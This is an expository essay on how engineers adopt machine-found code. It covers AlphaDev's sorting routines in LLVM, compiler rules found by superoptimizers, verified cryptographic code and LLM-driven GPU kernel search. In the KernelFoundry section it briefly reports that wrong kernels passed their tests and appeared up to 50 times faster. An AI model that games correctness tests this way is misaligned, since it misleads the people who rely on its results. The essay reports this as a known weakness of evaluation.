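Engineers who want to use superoptimized code have to decide how much of it they need to understand. Some rewrite it as ordinary source code. Others turn individual discoveries into general rules that a reviewer can judge. Still others rely on a proof and don't read the code.

### AlphaDev's routines in C++

libc++ is the C++ standard library of LLVM, an open-source compiler project. Its std::sort function splits a long list into smaller and smaller pieces, and has separate routines for pieces of three, four and five numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues reverse-engineered AlphaDev's assembly for these sizes into C++ and submitted it to LLVM to replace the existing routines.

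The C++ version of AlphaDev's sorting code relies on two small functions. One is an ordinary compare-and-swap, and the other inserts a number into a pair that is already in order. In a later copy of the code from LLVM, a comment above the second function states that the pair is assumed to be in order, which gives readers the reason AlphaDev's swap move can leave out a copy instruction.

The routines for three and five numbers use both functions. The routine for four uses only the compare-and-swap, because AlphaDev could not shorten the standard network.

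The structure of the C++ suggests why the 43-instruction program for five numbers suited it better than AlphaDev's shortest, which has 42. The three insertions account for all but one of the saved instructions. The last saving comes from reusing a register loaded directly from memory, which a C++ programmer can't easily specify because the compiler chooses the registers.

The supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues compares the new library code with the old. The table shows the change in running time, so a negative number means the new code is faster.

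| Numbers sorted | Intel, 32-bit integers | ARM, 32-bit integers | AMD, 32-bit integers | Intel, floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55% | −51% | −60% | −61% |
| 5 | −71% | −61% | −70% | −71% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | no clear change | +1.2% |

Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the swap move for the speedup. But the four-number routine, which doesn't use the swap move, took 57.5% to 70% less time on the same integers, about as large a gain as the other two routines. So most of the improvement must come from removing jumps, which people already knew how to do with sorting networks.

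For long lists, changing how std::sort splits them mattered much more. In *Modify std::sort*, nilayvaish (2022) reported that BlockQuickSort, a published algorithm that avoids jumps when dividing a list, improved performance on numbers by up to 50%.

### Ten weeks of review

Marco Gelmi, one of AlphaDev's developers, submitted the patch to LLVM on 24 January 2022, more than a year before the *Nature* paper appeared. In the review thread, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (marcogelmi, 2022), LLVM maintainer Nikolas Klauser replied within half an hour, objecting to the name "__magic_swap" and asking for something more meaningful. The functions ended up with descriptive names, such as "__partially_sorted_swap".

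On 1 February, Klauser (2022) reported checking the sorting logic and approved it. A reviewer therefore needed at most eight days to follow AlphaDev's routines in C++, and probably much less. The remaining questions were about how the new code would behave inside the library.

One of these was which types of data the code should sort. The code is fast only if the compiler turns its choices between values into conditional moves. When Gelmi tried it on a slightly more complicated type, an integer that may be missing, the compiler apparently didn't use them, and sorting four values on an ARM processor took 14% longer. Klauser knew of no way to force the compiler to use conditional moves. When machine-found assembly is translated into source code, the compiler may not produce the instructions that made the original fast.

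O'Dwyer (2022), reviewing the same patch, noticed that the new code made unnecessary copies of the comparator, the function that programmers can pass to std::sort to define their own order. O'Dwyer asked why an existing test hadn't caught this and guessed that the test data had the wrong shape. marcogelmi found instead that the test had never run the new code, because the test sorted pointers and the new code handled only numbers.

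Dionne (2022), another reviewer, asked what would happen if a comparator was very slow. AlphaDev's code avoids jumps but makes more comparisons on average, so a slow comparator could make it slower than the old code. Dionne suggested using it only with simple comparators. The later copy of the library does this by using the branchless routines only to sort numbers into ordinary ascending or descending order.

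Klauser committed the patch on 8 April 2022.

### A return value that is always true

The translated code is now ordinary source code, so people outside the AlphaDev project can change it. In March 2024, Ashouri proposed a rewrite, *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, that made the compiled three-number sort one copy instruction shorter. The translation had evidently not preserved the shortest possible program, even though the purpose of AlphaDev's search had been to save a single instruction.

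Ashouri's version was also easier to follow. It compares the new number with the smaller member of the sorted pair and then with the larger, and in both comparisons "true" means numbers have to move. In the existing version, "true" means numbers have to move in the first comparison but can stay in the second. Klauser (2024) asked how the change improved things, and the later copy of the library still has the old form.

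That copy also contains a mistake that the proposed rewrite might have prevented. In March 2024 the insertion function returned nothing, but it now returns a value meant to show whether it moved any numbers. It returns "true" unless both comparisons are true. Both can be true only if the last number is smaller than the middle one, but the function assumes those two are already in order. So it always returns "true", even for 1, 2, 3, where nothing moves. The numbers still come out sorted, but a caller can't use the value to skip work when they were already in order.

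LLVM's change log suggests when this happened. In August 2024, Klauser merged the branchless routines with the ordinary ones, which already returned such a value. Dionne reverted the merge in September because it slowed down sorting, and Klauser restored it in October. The merge had slowed sorting on small inputs but had also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones.

### Labels for unexplained instructions

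In 1992, Granlund and Kenner found another way to put machine-discovered sequences into readable source. GCC describes each processor in a file of patterns, each of which pairs a formula for what some code computes with the instructions that compute it. One new pattern pairs the formula a + (b ≤ c), where the comparison counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, with the two RS/6000 instructions that GSO had found for it.

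A compiler maintainer can see what the two instructions are for without working out how they use the carry. GCC matches C code for "if b is at most c, add 1 to a" to the formula and generates the two instructions without a jump. Granlund and Kenner describe writing these patterns as straightforward but "sometimes tedious".

The formula doesn't help a maintainer who has to change the instructions, but in one case Granlund and Kenner could run the search again. They learned that a coming processor would no longer support three of the RS/6000's instructions in hardware, so they removed these from GSO and repeated every search. The four signed comparisons now needed four instructions instead of three. A person who had invented the original sequences by hand would have had to work out new ones.

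This approach suits short sequences with a simple purpose. The pattern for two instructions is already about ten lines long, and it works only because one short formula describes everything the instructions do. GSO had only tested its sequences, so the formula and the instructions could in principle give different results on an untested input.

### From a single find to a general rule

A rule that covers many programs is more useful to a compiler than one improved program. Suppose a superoptimizer finds that shifting a 32-bit number left by 3 places and then right by 3 places gives the same result as a bitwise AND with 536,870,911. This helps only with 32-bit numbers and shifts of 3. The general rule is that shifting left and then right by the same distance clears that many bits at the top of the number. The constant for the AND is a row of ones, as wide as the number, shifted right by the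 same distance. For an 8-bit number and a shift of 3, it is 31.

The second version also explains the odd-looking constant and shows when the rule stops working, such as when the two distances differ. Turning a discovery into a rule a compiler can use often takes the same work as explaining it.

Souper, the superoptimizer by Sasnauskas and colleagues, searches for improvements to LLVM's intermediate code, the form a program has between source code and assembly. They reported in 2017 that people had added optimizations suggested by Souper to both LLVM and Microsoft's C++ compiler, writing them by hand. They also had Souper apply its optimizations automatically, without anyone reading them, which made the Clang compiler's executable about 3 megabytes, or 4.4%, smaller.

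Mukherjee and Regehr's *Hydra* (2024) automatically turns a single optimization into a general rule. It replaces constants with variables, looks for formulas that connect them, and tries to make the rule work for numbers of any width. Mukherjee and Regehr tested it on missed optimizations that people had reported to LLVM without a general version, and it generalized 75% of them. Hydra can also write the C++ code for the compiler.

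Developers can check such rules with *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which uses a solver to compare LLVM code before and after a change. For example, Alive2 would reject replacing the test "x + 1 is greater than x" with "true" for signed 8-bit numbers, because adding 1 to the largest, 127, gives −128. It would accept the change if the code guaranteed that the addition never overflows. Whether a rule is correct can therefore depend on a guarantee elsewhere in the code, which a human reviewer can easily overlook.

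Language models have made it easier to find candidate optimizations. *LPO* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes a shorter version of some LLVM code and Alive2 checks it. If the proposal is wrong, the model gets the counterexample. In 11 months of occasional testing, the system found 62 missed optimizations. LLVM's developers confirmed 28 of these and had already fixed another 13.

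These numbers are far smaller than the roughly 5,100 rules in Bansal and Aiken's database, which nobody had to approve one by one. LLVM's contributor guidelines explain part of the difference. Each new rule of this kind should come with an Alive2 proof, which should use general values instead of particular constants where possible. The guidelines also say that a correct rule can do more harm than good, because every rule takes reviewers' time, complicates the compiler and slows it down a little. Reviewers can therefore reject a rule they fully understand if it rarely applies to real programs.

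### Cryptographic code that nobody has to read

Cryptography is a good place to use machine-found code without reading it. A few short routines take up much of the running time, a mathematical formula defines exactly what each should compute, and a mistake can expose secrets. Programmers have often written these routines in assembly by hand, which makes them fast but hard to review.

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) searches for fast versions automatically. It starts from a list of arithmetic operations produced by Fiat Cryptography, a system that generates such code with a proof of correctness. It then randomly moves an operation or chooses a different instruction for it, and measures each version's speed on the actual processor. Unlike STOKE's changes, these are designed to keep the program correct at every step.

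A separate checker, proved correct in Coq, works out what CryptOpt's final assembly computes and compares it with the original operations. A user has to trust the descriptions of the function and the processor, but not the search. CryptOpt produced the fastest known code for arithmetic on two widely used elliptic curves, one of them Bitcoin's, on Intel processors that were recent at the time. Its output is a long list of instructions in an order chosen by timing, with no explanation beyond the operations it started from.

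*Fast and Clean* (Abdulrahman, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a more cautious approach, called SLOTHY. A person chooses the algorithm and the instructions and writes a readable assembly program. A solver then uses a model of the processor to find the best order for the instructions and assign the registers. It can also arrange a loop so that one pass starts before the previous one has finished.

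Suppose a program loads a number, doubles it, then loads a second number and doubles that. If a load takes several cycles, the processor has to wait twice. SLOTHY can put both loads first, so the second load runs while the first number is still loading. Reordering a loop of 50 instructions this way quickly makes it unreadable, but the algorithm stays the same. So anyone who wants to know why the program works can read the original, and software can check that each instruction in the new version still gets its inputs from the same places.

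SLOTHY matched or beat the best earlier code on all the tasks that Abdulrahman and colleagues tried, including parts of two new encryption and signature standards. It cannot replace one calculation with another, so it could never have found Massalin's signum program, which uses a different calculation in place of comparisons and jumps. But nobody has to explain a long optimized program, because the part that needs explaining stays in a file that a person wrote. The mlkem-native library, which implements one of the new standards, uses SLOTHY for its ARM assembly and includes proofs that the optimized code is correct.

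### A scheduling rule in one formula

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system behind the 48-product multiplication scheme, usually searches over source code instead of assembly. Its best-known use at Google produced a rule for deciding which machine in a data center should run a job. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) says the team preferred this method to training a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug a short piece of code and predict what it will do.

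The rule looks at the share x of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and the share y of its free memory. It gives the machine a penalty of

x + y + x/y + y/x,

and machines with a low penalty are preferable. A job that needs 20% of both gets a penalty of 0.2 + 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.4. One that needs 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory gets 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 4 = 4.75.

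The last two terms are smallest when x and y are equal. A job that takes equal shares leaves free capacity and free memory in the same proportion as before, so the machine is less likely to run out of one while the other sits unused. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room. These effects explain the shape of the formula, but not why all four terms should have equal weight. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule, which had been in use for more than a year, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

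Some of AlphaEvolve's results are harder to read. It made one part of a language model 32% faster by changing compiler-generated intermediate code that people don't normally edit. Random tests checked the changes during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers checked the result. In December 2025 Google began offering the system to selected cloud customers.

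### Kernels for graphics processors

Much recent work on machine-written code concerns GPU kernels, small programs that graphics processors run in many copies at once to train and use AI models. They are longer than most superoptimized programs and contain loops, and their speed depends heavily on how they move data through the processor's memory.

*KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to rewrite kernels and keeps the best ones as starting points. A kernel that doesn't compile scores 0, and one that compiles but gives wrong answers scores 0.1. A correct kernel scores at least 0.5, and its score rises with speed, reaching 1 at a target that is normally twice the speed of the standard version. On a common set of test problems, the resulting kernels were 2.3 times as fast on average.

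The system also sorts kernels into 64 groups by how they use memory, how much they restructure the calculation, and how their parallel parts coordinate. This is meant to keep the search from producing the same kind of program repeatedly, but a reader could also use a kernel's group as a rough description of what to look for, such as data copied into fast shared memory. The system assigns the groups by searching the code for known patterns. That works for a memory instruction, but it seems a weak way to recognize a "novel/asymptotically improved algorithm", which the highest level of restructuring is supposed to contain.

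A kernel counts as correct here if it agrees with a reference program on test inputs. Wiedemann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which wrong kernels passed their tests and appeared to be up to 50 times faster. A proof would rule out such errors, but kernels mostly use floating-point numbers, and adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding. A fast kernel and its reference may therefore give slightly different answers even when both are acceptable, so a solver can't simply check that they are equal.

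### Getting the formula back

Some tools try to recover a readable formula from an optimized kernel. In *Verified Lifting of Deep learning Operators*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate one on softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The kernel finds the largest number, subtracts it from every number, raises e to each result, and divides each of those powers by their sum.

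The tool first runs the kernel on a list of three symbols instead of numbers, which gives a long expression for each output. It then looks for a short formula that produces all three expressions, and a solver confirms the match. This covers only lists of length three. For longer inputs, the tool treats the parallel copies of the kernel as passes of one loop and proves that the outputs finished so far are correct before and after each pass.

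The result still subtracts the largest number. To remove this subtraction, the tool applies rules of algebra such as e^(a−b) = e^a / e^b. The same factor then appears above and below the division line and cancels, which leaves the textbook formula for softmax, in which e raised to each number is divided by the sum of all these powers.

Zhan and colleagues collected 33 kernels from two open-source projects. Their tool found formulas for 32 and proved 28 of them correct, while an earlier tool found formulas for 13. This is encouraging for people who want to understand long optimized code, because a formula's length depends on what the kernel computes rather than how many lines it took to make it fast.

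But the shorter formula also omits a subtraction that the program needs. For the inputs 1,000 and 1,001, e^1,000 is far too large for an ordinary floating-point number, so a program that followed the textbook formula would divide infinity by infinity. The original kernel first subtracts 1,001 from both inputs, which gives −1 and 0, and correctly returns about 0.27 and 0.73. The rule that removed the subtraction is true of exact numbers but fails for floating-point numbers. Someone who knew only the recovered formula might delete the subtraction as useless.

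### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, which users may not follow. C++ requires a comparator to be consistent, so that if a comes before b, then b doesn't come before a. One optimization of std::sort relied on this to skip some checks. Programs with inconsistent comparators then began reading memory outside their lists, and the maintainers removed the optimization from a release, according to LLVM's change log. The new code was correct under the rules of the language, so a proof based on them would have succeeded.

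Some functions have no single correct output. A hash function turns data into a number that programs use to find the data again quickly, and almost any function will do if different data rarely get the same number. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that a hash function's correctness depends on how often these collisions occur. DeepMind also used AlphaDev to find a faster hash function, which Google released in its Abseil library in 2023. Its developers could measure collisions on test data, but they had no reference function to use in an equivalence check.

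Most proofs of equivalence also don't cover running time. An attacker who can time a cryptographic program may be able to work out the secret key if the program takes a jump that depends on the key. Programmers avoid such jumps with masks like those in Massalin's minimum program. In 2024 Antoon Purnal showed that some versions of Clang replaced a mask in the reference code for Kyber, a new encryption method, with a jump. The mask and the jump give the same output for every input, so an equivalence check would accept either, but the jump let Purnal recover the secret key from the timing within minutes.

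Later changes cause a different problem, because a proof about one version of a program doesn't cover the next, and someone who has only the finished instructions has little to work from. With SLOTHY, a programmer can edit the readable version and run the solver again. With CryptOpt, a change to the formula or a new processor requires another search, but the same checker can verify the result. Both methods require somebody to maintain the tools for as long as people use the code, whereas a maintainer who understands a sorting routine in C++ can change it with a text editor.
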